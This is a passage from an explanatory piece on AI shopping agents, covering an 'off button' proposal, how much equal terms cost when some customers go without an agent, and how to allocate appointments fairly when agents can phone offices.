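Making agents free doesn't help people who can't or don't want to use one, and most Americans in one survey didn't plan to use AI for their holiday shopping. Others may want an agent only for certain purchases. Bartholomew and Becher propose that every shopping agent have an "off button", so that people can choose a gift themselves or take part in a boycott. Ana might let an agent renew her insurance but pick her sister's birthday present herself.

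For going without an agent to be a real choice, a person needs the same prices and the same chance of getting what she wants. She also needs enough time to respond, since an offer that expires in two seconds is open only to agents. Somebody has to pay the extra cost of serving her. Suppose a company has 1,000 customers, and 200 of them order by phone at an extra cost of $5 each. Equal terms would mean charging all 1,000 customers $1 more instead of charging those 200 people $5 more.

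Equal terms are harder to offer when prices are negotiable. Suppose an internet company charges $80 a month, and agents bargain the bill down to $60 for 300 of its 1,000 customers. A rule could require the company to give everyone else the same discount automatically. But a $20 discount would then cost the company $20,000 a month instead of $6,000, so it would probably resist the agents harder. If everyone ended up paying $75, as might happen, customers without agents would save $5 a month, but those with agents would lose $15 of their $20 discount.

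Reserving some appointments for people who call an office wouldn't keep agents out, because Muse can make phone calls. Reserving them for people who come in person would exclude most agents, but also anyone who can't travel or take time off work. A ballot that stays open for several days and takes entries online, by phone and by post would avoid both problems, as long as the office checks that nobody enters twice.
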